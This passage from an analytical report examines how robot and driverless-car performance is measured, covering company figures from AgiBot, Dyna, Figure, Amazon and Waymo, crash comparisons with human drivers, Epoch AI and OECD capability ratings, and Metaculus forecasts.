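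AgiBot also has a conflict of interest, because it defined Worken, decides what counts as one, and calculates the totals in-house. It has applied to register Worken as a trademark. It does not yet bill customers by the Worken, but a senior executive, Wang Chuang, described a possible future in which they buy packages of work and pay that way. A Worken total would be much better evidence if the customer or an auditor kept the log and AgiBot published the staff hours next to it.

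### AgiBot on a tablet line

AgiBot's factory work is easier to assess. At a Longcheer electronics factory in Nanchang, its wheeled humanoid G2 robots put tablets into a testing station and sort them afterwards. Particle's *AGIBOT Sets 2026 ‘Deployment Year One’ After Robots Go Live* reports the company's figures of up to 310 tablets an hour and a cycle of 19 to 20 seconds. A robot that moves one tablet per cycle can handle at most 189 an hour, so 310 is probably the combined output of two or more robots.

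The reliability figures are high but vague. *Roboty humanoidalne zmieniają przemysł* (Wojciechowska, 2026) reports a success rate close to 100% during a six-day livestream of G2 robots in a factory. At 310 tablets an hour around the clock, six days would total about 44,600 tablets, so "close to 100%" could mean about 45 failures (at 99.9%) or about 450 (at 99%).

Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for AgiBot's robots in telling good products from faulty ones. If this refers to the same kind of station, the testing equipment presumably detects the faults, and the robot only has to put the tablet in the right place.

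### Dyna's napkins and towels

Dyna Robotics has published more about sustained work than most companies. In April 2025 it announced that DYNA-1, a model that controls a pair of fixed arms, had folded napkins for 24 hours without intervention. It had a 99.4% success rate and worked at 60% of human speed. The number of napkins varies by account: over 700 in SiliconANGLE, over 800 in RoboticsTomorrow (2025), and over 850 in Rivière and Denain's survey.

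Even the highest count works out at one napkin every 102 seconds. If that is 60% of human speed, the person in the comparison took about a minute per napkin. That seems slow for someone who folds napkins for a living, unless the fold was elaborate. The robot's relative speed would be lower if it were compared with a faster person.

The robot seems slow because it keeps trying until it succeeds. A heise online reporter at the CES trade show in 2026 saw it take up to five tries to catch a corner. Retrying makes sense in a laundry, where an extra half minute matters little and a robot that stops trying needs a person to step in.

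Commercial work is stronger evidence than a single internal run. At Monster Laundry, Dyna's system folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. That is about 2,200 towels a day. Dyna's robots run for up to 16 hours a day at customers' sites, so a single robot would have had to fold a towel every 26 seconds, nearly four times the napkin rate. Either the towels were much easier to fold than the napkins or several robots shared the work. Without knowing how many robots were used, we can't calculate each one's hourly output.

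A later release shows that success rates can hide poor quality, since a robot can finish folding nearly every towel and still leave more than half of them too untidy to use. Dyna Robotics (2026) reports a 99.9% task success rate for both DYNA-1 and its successor, DYNA-2. But when the company put them to work for a new customer without training them at that site, only 46% of DYNA-1's output passed the quality check, compared with 87% of DYNA-2's.

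The rise from 46% to 87% is substantial progress on a measure that matters to customers. These results also suggest that the 99% acceptance rate at Monster Laundry depended partly on familiarity with that laundry's towels and standards, although the two sites may have used different tests. With DYNA-2, the new customer would still have to refold 13 of every 100 items, and someone would have to inspect all 100 to find them.

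### Figure at BMW

Before Figure tested its humanoids in 30 rented homes, it put an older model to work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture for welding. In November 2025, Figure reported that the robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours and had contributed to more than 30,000 cars.

The hours amount to about 125 ten-hour shifts, or six months of weekdays for one robot. Output averaged 72 parts an hour, or one car every two and a half minutes at three parts per car, whereas Figure's target was a cycle of 84 seconds. The robots may have spent the rest of the time waiting for the line, so they were not necessarily too slow.

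Figure's other targets were correct placement more than 99% of the time and no interventions during a shift. These are the right targets, but they don't show what the robots achieved, and a count of interventions for each shift would be far more useful than the number of cars. Figure did identify the forearm as a leading source of hardware failures, a kind of weakness that appears only after months of use. It then replaced the model with a newer one, so the project never tested whether BMW would have kept those robots for years.

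### Amazon's million robots

Amazon (2025) announced in June 2025 that it had deployed its one millionth robot. Most of these robots have limited autonomy, according to Rivière and Denain. At the same time, Amazon introduced an AI model for the fleet that it expected to make the robots' travel 10% more efficient. That improvement would be worth a lot of money across a million robots, but it concerns traffic inside Amazon's own buildings.

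The Vulcan arm is better evidence of ability because it handles thousands of kinds of goods. Rivière and Denain put its speed at close to a person's for each operation, and higher over a whole day because it takes no breaks. Industry roboticists they interviewed estimated that reliability in this kind of warehouse work is over 99%, possibly 99.9%. These figures do not come from audited logs.

Amazon used Blue Jay for a much shorter time. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), an October 2025 announcement on Amazon's website, describes a system of several arms that combined three robotic stations into one. Amazon developed it in just over a year, compared with three or more for earlier systems, and was already testing it at a site in South Carolina. It could handle about 75% of the item types Amazon stores. In February 2026 Amazon added a note to the page saying that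 it was no longer using Blue Jay, but that the underlying technology would continue to support its employees.

The note gives no reason for the decision to stop. The arms may have worked badly, or worked well but cost too much. The 75% figure doesn't show which, because it describes the range of items the system could handle, not how often it handled them correctly. The system also left a quarter of item types to people or other machines, so Amazon would still have needed a second way to do the same job. The decision to stop is probably more informative than the launch, since Amazon had built and run the system and knew all the costs.

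Amazon's newest project, FAR-1, is at an earlier stage. Its Frontier AI & Robotics laboratory presented the model, which has 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), in December 2026. FAR-1 recognizes objects, estimates distances and predicts how a scene will change. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) reports that it can produce a short answer less than 200 milliseconds after a new camera image arrives. On a test of outlining objects from a text description, it scored 58.1, compared with 54.1 for SAM 3, a specialist model from Meta. This test measures only vision, and a robot that sees better may still drop things. If FAR-1 helps in the warehouse, robots that use it should call for human help less often.

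### When 99% is enough

The company Generalist announced in April 2026 that its GEN-1 model "crosses into production-level success rates", and Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) puts the rate at 99%. The success rate needed for production depends on how often the robot acts and how serious a failure is.

If a failure only takes up a person's time, the cost is easy to calculate:

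staff minutes per robot-hour = attempts per hour × failure rate × minutes per rescue

Suppose that a warehouse arm makes 300 picks an hour and each failure takes a person two minutes to fix. (The numbers are invented.)

| Success rate | Failures per hour | Staff minutes per robot-hour | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 60 | 1 |
| 99% | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 100 |

At 90% reliability, the arm needs a full-time minder, so it saves no labor. At 99%, one person can look after ten arms, and at 99.9%, a hundred. The real numbers would be somewhat lower, because two arms sometimes fail at once and one has to wait. In a trial of 50 attempts, a robot with 99% reliability and one with 99.9% would usually both have a perfect record, even though the first needs ten times as much staff.

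A lower success rate can be acceptable for a slower robot. At the pace of Dyna's napkin run, a 99% success rate would mean one badly folded napkin about every three hours, which can be fixed by folding it again.

Some failures do much more harm than a two-minute delay. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. A 1% failure rate is a nuisance if a later test catches every loose connector, but it could put faulty batteries into cars if the test misses some. A home robot that puts away 40 glasses and plates a day and breaks one in a hundred would break about 12 a month, and few households would keep it.

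A developer can therefore make a robot more useful without raising its success rate. If the robot detects its own failures, stops safely and calls for help, each failure is less disruptive. Vulcan does this when it encounters an item it can't handle. A robot that doesn't detect its failures needs someone to check all its work, which may take as long as doing the work by hand.

### Changing the workplace instead of the robot

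Warehouse robots reach these success rates partly because their owners make the job easier in advance. Vulcan works in an area without people, so it doesn't have to watch for them. Its fixed arm makes only small horizontal and vertical movements. A person doing the same job in an ordinary stockroom would have to find the shelf and walk to it while avoiding colleagues.

Kura Sushi divides its work in a similar way. Conveyor belts bring the plates to the tables, and the KettyBot only has to bring the drinks. Staples Canada went further and removed the conveyors from its largest fulfillment center, outside Toronto, to make room for robots. The center handles nearly half of the company's online orders in Canada. A robot with a narrow range of skills can do a great deal of work once the owner has rebuilt a site of this size.

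Makers of humanoids promise to make such changes unnecessary. In the release that mentions "attention value", AgiBot claims humanoids can enter spaces designed for people without any modification to those spaces. Yet in a separate AgiBot release, Longcheer says integrating the G2 into its tablet line took four months. That is fast for factory automation, and Longcheer says the robots met all its key targets, but a new employee could presumably learn to load tablets into a tester within a day or two.

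Good results from a redesigned workplace are therefore evidence about the robot and the building together. The layout, the software and the choice of which tasks to leave to others replace some of the skill a person would need. Factories have improved productivity this way for more than a century, and it doesn't count against the robot as a product. But it limits what the record can show about AI, because the same robot might fail in another building. A steady fall in the time it takes to get a robot working at each new site would be better evidence of generality, much like a fall in the hours of demonstrations needed for each new chore.

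### What companies leave out

Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell or own the robots and choose what to publish. Many are maximums, which can be accurate but far from what the robots do on a typical day. AgiBot's robots, for example, handle "up to" 310 tablets an hour, and Dyna's run for up to 16 hours a day.

A company can also pick its best run, just as it can pick the best take of a video. A robot that needs help three times in an average 24-hour run, at random moments, will still get through about one run in 20 without any:

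e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

There is no sign that Dyna picked its napkin run this way, and the towel record suggests that its robots are reliable. But a single run can't rule out this kind of selection, as a log of every run could.

Unreported failures distort the record more than flattering numbers do. Companies announce launches with a press release and a success rate, but they usually don't announce that a robot has been withdrawn. Blue Jay is unusual because Amazon corrected the original announcement. A list of deployments compiled from announcements alone would include many that had already ended. Its average success rate would also be too high, because the robots that worked worst would be the least likely to have a published figure.

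Customers can partly correct this by setting the targets themselves and buying only if the robots meet them. The logistics company GXO and the humanoid maker Apptronik plan to begin trials in working warehouses in 2027, with jointly agreed targets for productivity and safety. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the rollout, planned over four years, depends on meeting those targets. The announcement is therefore almost no evidence that the robots can do the work. A large order after the trials would be good evidence of whether they can, as would a cancellation if GXO made it public.

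## Driverless cars as a long-running case

Operators of driverless cars have less choice about what they disclose than Amazon had when it withdrew Blue Jay. California has required annual reports on road tests since 2014, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has collected crash reports since 2021. Driving therefore has the longest public record of autonomous machines at work. Over that time, observers have judged the cars by miles driven, how often a person took over, paid rides and, most recently, crashes compared with those of human drivers.

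### Miles driven

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, drove 635,868 test miles in California in 2016, over 95% of the total for all companies, according to Harris in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, by Waymo's own count.

Mileage measures experience rather than skill, since a mile on an empty suburban street counts as much as a mile through a city center at rush hour. Mileage also overstates how much transport the cars provide. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) puts Waymo's driving in the state at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, of which only 32.3 million were with passengers. Mileage is most useful as the denominator of other measures.

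### Disengagements

Under California's old rules, a disengagement occurred when the autonomous mode shut off because the technology had failed, or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. It was the driving equivalent of an intervention. In 2016 Waymo reported 124 disengagements, or about 0.2 per 1,000 miles, while Bosch reported over 1,400 in 983 miles. Taken literally, these figures would make Waymo's cars about 7,500 times as reliable as Bosch's.

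The companies were counting different things. Waymo's test drivers took over from the car many thousands of times a year. As Harris explains, the company then simulated what the car would have done if the driver had not acted, and reported only the cases in which it would have done something unsafe. Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles, nearly all of them by four cars over one long weekend, possibly during the filming of a promotional video. Reuters (2020) reported that Chris Urmson, who once ran Waymo's program and later co-founded its competitor Aurora, wrote on his blog that "these numbers mean little when there's no clear definition".

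A company could also improve its figure by testing on easier roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. This is Müller's measure-target confusion, and it is dangerous here because a driver who waits too long may crash.

For 2019, Waymo and General Motors' Cruise reported similar figures, 13,219 and 12,221 miles per disengagement respectively, according to Claims Journal (2020). In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. California withdrew Cruise's driverless permits following claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, and General Motors later closed the service. Cruise's conduct towards the regulator was part of the reason, so the outcome does not reflect only the quality of its software. Still, there was no sign in the disengagement figures that the two companies would fare so differently.

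Disengagement reports also covered only testing. They excluded the commercial driving a company did once it had a deployment permit, just as its system matured. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) says the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies", and two months later the department abolished them. Companies must now report system failures, hard braking during tests, and immobilizations, which are stops in a traffic lane that end only when someone retrieves or drives the car. A hard-braking event must slow the car by at least 3 meters per second, at more than 5 meters per second squared, for at least half a second. This definition leaves much less to a company's judgment than "when safety requires".

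### Paid rides

Waymo's weekly rides grew 25-fold, from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which projected a million a week by early 2026 if growth continued at that rate. Growth slowed instead, and weekly rides roughly doubled over the next 19 months, to over half a million in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

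Like robot sales, the number of rides depends on prices, permits and fleet size. But rides are better evidence of ability than sales, because each ride is a completed job with nobody in the driver's seat. A service of this size also needs very high reliability, because if 1% of rides went wrong, Waymo would have about 5,000 failures a week.

### How to compare crashes with human drivers

Driverless-car companies must report to NHTSA almost any contact that causes even slight damage. Human crash statistics come from police reports, which omit most scrapes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the companies' crash descriptions for *Rise of the machines* (2026) and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard, as Carrier Management (2026) reports. Counting all 736 would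 have inflated the companies' crash rates more than fourfold.

Waymo avoids this problem by comparing only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. It uses crash and mileage data for human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. The weighting matters because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

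The two rates must also use the same unit. When two cars collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. American drivers have about 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet's record counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash, so comparing it with the figure of 1.9 would make the fleet look 1.8 times worse than it is.

Finally, people do not report every crash. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32% of human injury crashes, so the corrected human rate is:

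police-reported rate ÷ (1 − 0.32) ≈ 1.47 × police-reported rate

These are Waymo's results through June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The injury figure corresponds to about 183 crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%. The airbag comparison also shows an 82% reduction, with no such correction. The last row is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Chance could have produced three crashes even if the long-run average were nearly nine, which would still be an 85% reduction. However, Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in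 time, and with so few crashes, even two or three unknown cases would matter.

Peer-reviewed studies have used this method on smaller mileages. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes a 2024 paper by Waymo's researchers, who found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles but only 55% fewer police-reported ones. The follow-up by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The injury figure has stayed near 80% while the mileage grew almost fortyfold and the service spread to new cities.

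### Why deaths are still too rare to compare

Injury crashes are common enough that human drivers in Waymo's cities average one per 265,000 miles. Deaths are much rarer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an American rate of about 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would be expected to cause:

271.3 million × 1.34 / 100 million ≈ 3.6 deaths

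By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 224 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was below that of human drivers. Waymo has passed that distance, but the rule applies only to a record with no deaths. The California State Assembly counts two deaths in crashes that driverless-car companies have reported to NHTSA since 2021. If both involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel, the record would be very weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers, because a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have two deaths or fewer about 30% of the time.

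A company would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that its cars are half as deadly as human drivers. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo would reach that total in about six years. These figures are rough because the national death rate includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it publishes no separate comparison of deaths.

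### Independent checks and critics

Waymo collects the data, chooses the benchmark and benefits from the result. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) accept that an operator's access is often necessary because outsiders lack the mileage, but they call for transparent methods and independent replication where feasible.

The IIHS study comes closest to that. IIHS used mileage from Waymo but judged the crashes itself, and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles. It compared crashes that Waymo should have reported with crashes that people actually reported, which probably understates Waymo's advantage. Injury crashes fell by 81%, according to Streetsblog USA (2026), almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

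The agreement is much weaker city by city. The first three columns of figures below are Waymo's, and the last is from IIHS.

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | IIHS reduction, police-reportable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |

San Francisco is Waymo's best city in one study and its worst in the other. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low IIHS figure. If San Francisco's police record fewer minor crashes, the human crash rate there will look too low. The percentages in the table also depend heavily on the human drivers used for comparison. Waymo's injury rate is nearly the same in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but the human benchmark is almost three times as high in San Francisco.

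Streetsblog USA also objects that the human benchmark is far too low because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive person would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles sober people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated directly. A related objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people in recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, still wants more data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes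 before its members price automated miles differently.

Better software may not lower Waymo's crash rate much further. Almost half of its injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and Teoh and colleagues found that its cars rear-end others 91% less often than human drivers do but are rear-ended only 40% less often. In most of these crashes, another driver probably ran into the Waymo. The car in front is sometimes at fault, and NHTSA once investigated Cruise because its cars braked hard for no good reason. But when Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, the one most clearly the company's fault involved a detached wheel rather than a software error.

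### Construction zones and a blackout

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another appeared to try to get past a traffic break, where highway patrol officers hold back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that Waymo had already taken corrective action after its cars drove into construction zones in May. After the ban, the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), and its cars kept running on city streets.

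None of this contradicts the 82% figure, which excludes freeways. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so this wouldn't have changed the figure even if freeways had counted. A crash rate leaves out dangerous behavior that doesn't lead to a crash. The state's regulator judged the risk to construction workers from the behavior itself, without waiting for an injury.

Driverless cars are also more likely than human drivers to share the same mistakes, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software. A scene that one car handles badly will probably cause trouble for the next. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, the traffic lights went out and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the California State Assembly.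 The usual confidence intervals treat crashes as independent events, so they are of little use for judging a rare situation that affects hundreds of cars at once.

### What the remote staff do

Waymo's cars can get help from a person. California distinguishes a remote driver, who performs some or all of the driving in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information or a new goal while the car drives itself. Waymo says it uses remote assistance, in which an agent provides context when the car requests it in uncommon situations. The company also says an outside audit confirmed that the cars are autonomous.

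That seems fair for nearly all of the driving, since a person who answers a question about a blocked lane is not steering. But each answer is still an intervention, so the crash rate measures the cars and their helpers together. California's new measures leave out ordinary requests for advice and include a stop only if someone has to retrieve or drive the car, so many of the blackout stops might not qualify. The number of requests per thousand miles would be a useful measure of how much the software can do alone. Staffing also matters, because a team large enough for scattered requests on an ordinary day can be far too small when every traffic light in a district fails.

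### Why it took so long

California first regulated tests with safety drivers in 2014 and driverless cars in 2018. Reuters was reporting delays in the rollout by early 2020, and rides did not reach 10,000 a week until 2023, long after the industry's early forecasts.

Part of the reason is that human drivers are so reliable. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) equates 6.1 million miles with over 500 years of driving by an average American, or about 12,000 miles a year. Waymo's 2019 cars therefore went about a year of average driving between disengagements, while human drivers in Waymo's cities go about 22 years between injury crashes. A disengagement is much less serious than an injury, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest how much work can remain after a demonstration looks flawless to a passenger. The remaining errors occur in scenes that most test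 drives never include.

### From driving to handling objects

Waymo's record is very weak evidence that a robot could load a dishwasher, because handling objects is a different problem from driving. A driverless car mainly has to avoid touching anything except the road, and its software controls little more than steering, acceleration and braking. A robot that handles objects has to touch them, coordinating many joints while it judges weight, friction and softness, which cameras show poorly. Housework also involves hundreds of tasks rather than one, and it lacks the written rules and painted lanes that guide driving.

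The measurement methods don't carry over completely either. Waymo could simulate what would have happened without a takeover because cars are rigid and predictable until they collide. Simulators are much worse at modeling contact, as X2Real's glasses task showed, so a developer can't reliably tell whether a robot would have folded a towel if nobody had stepped in.

Deploying robots in laundries and warehouses need not take as long as deploying driverless cars. A driving error can kill, so cars had to become extremely reliable before anyone could remove the driver. Laundries and warehouses can accept far less reliable machines. This argument applies less to homes, where a robot may handle knives or work near small children.

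Measures of robot work are roughly where measures of driverless cars were when they relied on disengagement reports. Companies count interventions by their own definitions, and no regulator requires them to report failures in a common format. Robot work also lacks a human baseline like the one police reports provide for driving. To show that a household robot breaks fewer plates than a person, researchers would first have to measure how often people break them.

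## Expert assessments and forecasts

Robot work has no common human baseline, so any overall picture of what robots can do relies on judgment. An assessor defines a task and collects the available evidence, such as a company video, a paper with success rates or a conversation with an engineer. The assessor then decides how far to trust each item and places the task on a scale. This method can use evidence that a formula couldn't combine, but another assessor could watch the same videos and rate the task differently.

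### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

In their February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain assessed how well robots perform 14 tasks: five in industry, six in the home and three in navigation. They looked for tasks that matter economically, use skills other jobs need, and have enough demonstrations or deployments to judge. For each task, they took the best-performing robot of any shape and assigned one of five stages based on its reliability, speed relative to a person, cost, operating limits, and ability to handle new places and objects.

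| Stage | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production | commercial use with proven value | handling warehouse items of varying weight and fragility; underwater inspection |
| Pilot | real use in a few places or in limited ways | carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in lab | most of the skills shown, with reasonable reliability | sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
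| Significant limits in lab | single skills shown under severe constraints | connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | only fragments shown | assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

The stages are far apart, as one example from each shows. Hydrus, a $45,000 underwater vehicle in commercial use, can inspect pipes and cables at depths up to 300 meters. Wheeled robots have delivered food for Uber Eats in parts of Japan for nearly two years, but only in small zones, and such robots occasionally get stuck in the road. In an hour of uncut video, a Figure humanoid sorted packages at about a quarter of a worker's speed, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. A Unitree humanoid watering plants poured somewhat at random, sometimes onto the leaves or the floor. A robot at Berkeley helped assemble furniture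 by holding one type of plank in position while a person drove all the screws.

Rivière and Denain conclude that autonomy works where the environment is controlled or forgiving. A warehouse is controlled because its owner can arrange it around the robot. The sea can't be arranged this way, but it is forgiving because a vehicle that drifts slightly off course can still take its pictures. A robot can be 10 centimeters off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Homes are neither controlled nor forgiving. This distinction explains the order of the table better than human intuition does, since most people would find it easier to water a plant than to inspect a pipeline 300 meters underwater.

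The two researchers do not regard speed as the main obstacle, although most of the robots were three to ten times slower than people. They argue that a robot compensates by working 20 hours a day. That is 2.5 times an eight-hour shift, which falls slightly short even for robots that are three times slower.

### Where the ratings could have gone the other way

Rivière and Denain give a reason for every rating, so readers can see which ones are debatable. They rated carrying a person through a building as a pilot because several deployments together covered most of the task, although no single robot had done all of it and the airport wheelchairs they cite may follow fixed routes. They applied a stricter rule to kitchen cleaning. Two of its three parts were approaching "validated in lab", but they kept the task one stage lower because no single robot had combined all three.

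A task's stage also depends on how the researchers defined it. Robots had already grilled meat, made an omelet and cooked shrimp, but cooking is in the lowest stage because its definition includes learning new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. The totals depend on which tasks the researchers chose. The 14 do not include driverless taxis or robot vacuum cleaners, probably the two most successful kinds of autonomous machine. The share of tasks in production, two of 14, is therefore not an estimate of the share of physical work that robots can do.

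Much of the evidence came from companies' own videos. SkildAI's video of a robot putting earphones into their case ran at varying speeds, so Rivière and Denain could only guess how fast the robot worked. Underwater vehicles had no published reliability figures. The researchers inferred a rate well above 99% from years of commercial use, but customers might keep a less reliable machine if a failed dive costs them little. With only two raters, mistakes were also easier to miss. Rivière and Denain converted the underwater vehicle's speed of 1.5 knots to roughly 7 km/h, when it is less than 3 km/h.

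### What has changed since February

Later results have come closer to outdating the rating for laundry than any other rating. Rivière and Denain kept laundry at "validated in lab" because Dyna's commercial work covered only simple, uniform items. Since then, Sunday Robotics has reported almost no failures with single garments, and most of DYNA-2's output has passed a new customer's quality check. This work arguably counts as a pilot, at least for basic items.

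The evidence that robots can tidy is much stronger than it was in February, when the researchers saw no indication that Figure's tidying would transfer to new places. Figure has since tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they put away every toy in 40% of attempts. The rating is unchanged because this was a manufacturer's trial, not a deployment.

No robot in the survey had taken a trash bag out of an indoor bin, and in the most capable cooking demonstrations, people had cut the ingredients beforehand. By April, Ai and colleagues were testing π0.7 on taking out the trash and slicing a zucchini. However, they reported only progress scores, which are not enough to raise a rating.

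### The OECD's five levels

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators compare AI with human abilities instead of rating separate tasks. There are nine scales with five levels each, and level 5 represents the full human ability. Two of the scales concern robots: "manipulation" covers handling objects, and "robotic intelligence" covers acting independently in the world.

| Level | Manipulation: typical tasks | Robotic intelligence: typical tasks |
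|---|---|---|
| 1 | moving cereal boxes from pre-taught positions | vacuuming; basic automated assembly |
| 2 | putting toy blocks from a table into a container | carrying hospital supplies; picking fruit |
| 3 | setting a table; handling delicate materials | both transport and cleaning in a hospital |
| 4 | unloading a dishwasher; assembly in clutter | cooking with whatever ingredients are available |
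| 5 | helping a person dress; search and rescue | home help for disabled people; driving in diverse conditions |

OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* defines the rating as the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. Experts used formal tests where these existed, and otherwise relied on competitions, individual systems and their own judgment. For manipulation, Elena Messina found 11 suitable benchmark tasks, but none that covered levels 4 or 5 comprehensively. Four other researchers wrote the robotic intelligence scale after a literature review, workshops and interviews. Another 25 experts reviewed the indicators.

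Both scales are at level 2. The OECD finalized these ratings in November 2024 and planned a first update for early 2026, but no newer rating seems to have appeared. The OECD (2026) maps the indicators to occupations to estimate which jobs are most exposed to AI, so outdated ratings could also distort those estimates.

A new rating for manipulation might still be level 2. Amazon's Vulcan handles delicate goods reliably, which is a level 3 skill, but only in one kind of workplace. Figure's robots work in unfamiliar homes, but their 56% success rate is too low to count as robust.

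Robotic intelligence is harder to rate with a single number because each level combines several abilities, and a machine can excel at one hard task but be unable to do most easy ones. Waymo's cars come close to driving in diverse and changing conditions, a typical level 5 task. But level 5 also includes setting creative goals and generalizing across a wide range of tasks, which driverless cars do not do.

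Epoch AI's method is better at detecting recent change, because a new deployment can move a task up a stage within months, whereas robots could improve a great deal and still be at the OECD's level 2. The OECD's method is better at detecting breadth, because a narrow machine can reach Epoch AI's production stage but not a high level on the OECD's scales. It also allows comparison with other kinds of AI. In the same round of ratings, language was at level 3 and manipulation at level 2. But the OECD's experts defined each scale separately, so the same level on two scales may not represent equal capability, and language models have advanced greatly since 2024.

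### A model Ferrari as a test of general AI

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts of future events. In December 2026, its estimate for the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* was April 15, 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

The question behind this date includes physical work, though people often cite the date as a forecast about intelligence in general. According to the conditions reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the AI must show competence in diverse fields and pass a Turing test in which judges try hard to unmask it. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robot hardware and readable instructions.

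The Metaculus question written by Barnett (2020) resolves only when all its conditions are met, and the last to be met may well be the Ferrari assembly task. In October 2025 the forecast for this question was October 2033, compared with August 2027 for a separate Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which has no assembly task. The Ferrari task probably explains a good part of the six-year gap, since robotic assembly of flat-pack furniture was still at the early research stage. It can't explain the whole gap, because the other conditions also differ.

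One rule makes the assembly task much easier than it sounds, which is that a single demonstration is enough. Suppose the kit takes 300 steps (an invented number) and a robot succeeds at each with a probability of 99%. Its chance of finishing a car is then about 5%:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

However, a company could meet this condition with a robot that ruins 19 kits out of 20, because with 60 kits the robot would have about a 95% chance of finishing at least one.

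The forecast has also moved a lot. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) gave a median of April 2030 in February 2025, with the middle half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. By October 2025 the median had moved three and a half years later, and it has since returned to April 2030. The date is a poor measure of AI progress, since the field is unlikely to have gone backwards for most of 2025. More likely, forecasters changed their minds about what the conditions require, or different people took part.

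### Questions about robots

In April 2026, Denain and Rivière announced a series of robotics questions that Epoch AI had prepared with Metaculus. The page of the forecaster exmateriae, who posted them, shows these estimates in December 2026:

| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When could general-purpose robots first build a small house without human help? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will an organization or state launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
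| Will a military deploy at least 5,000 quadrupeds in an active conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million ground robots in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |
| How many robotics companies will be worth over $100 billion before 2032? | 4.49 | 15 |
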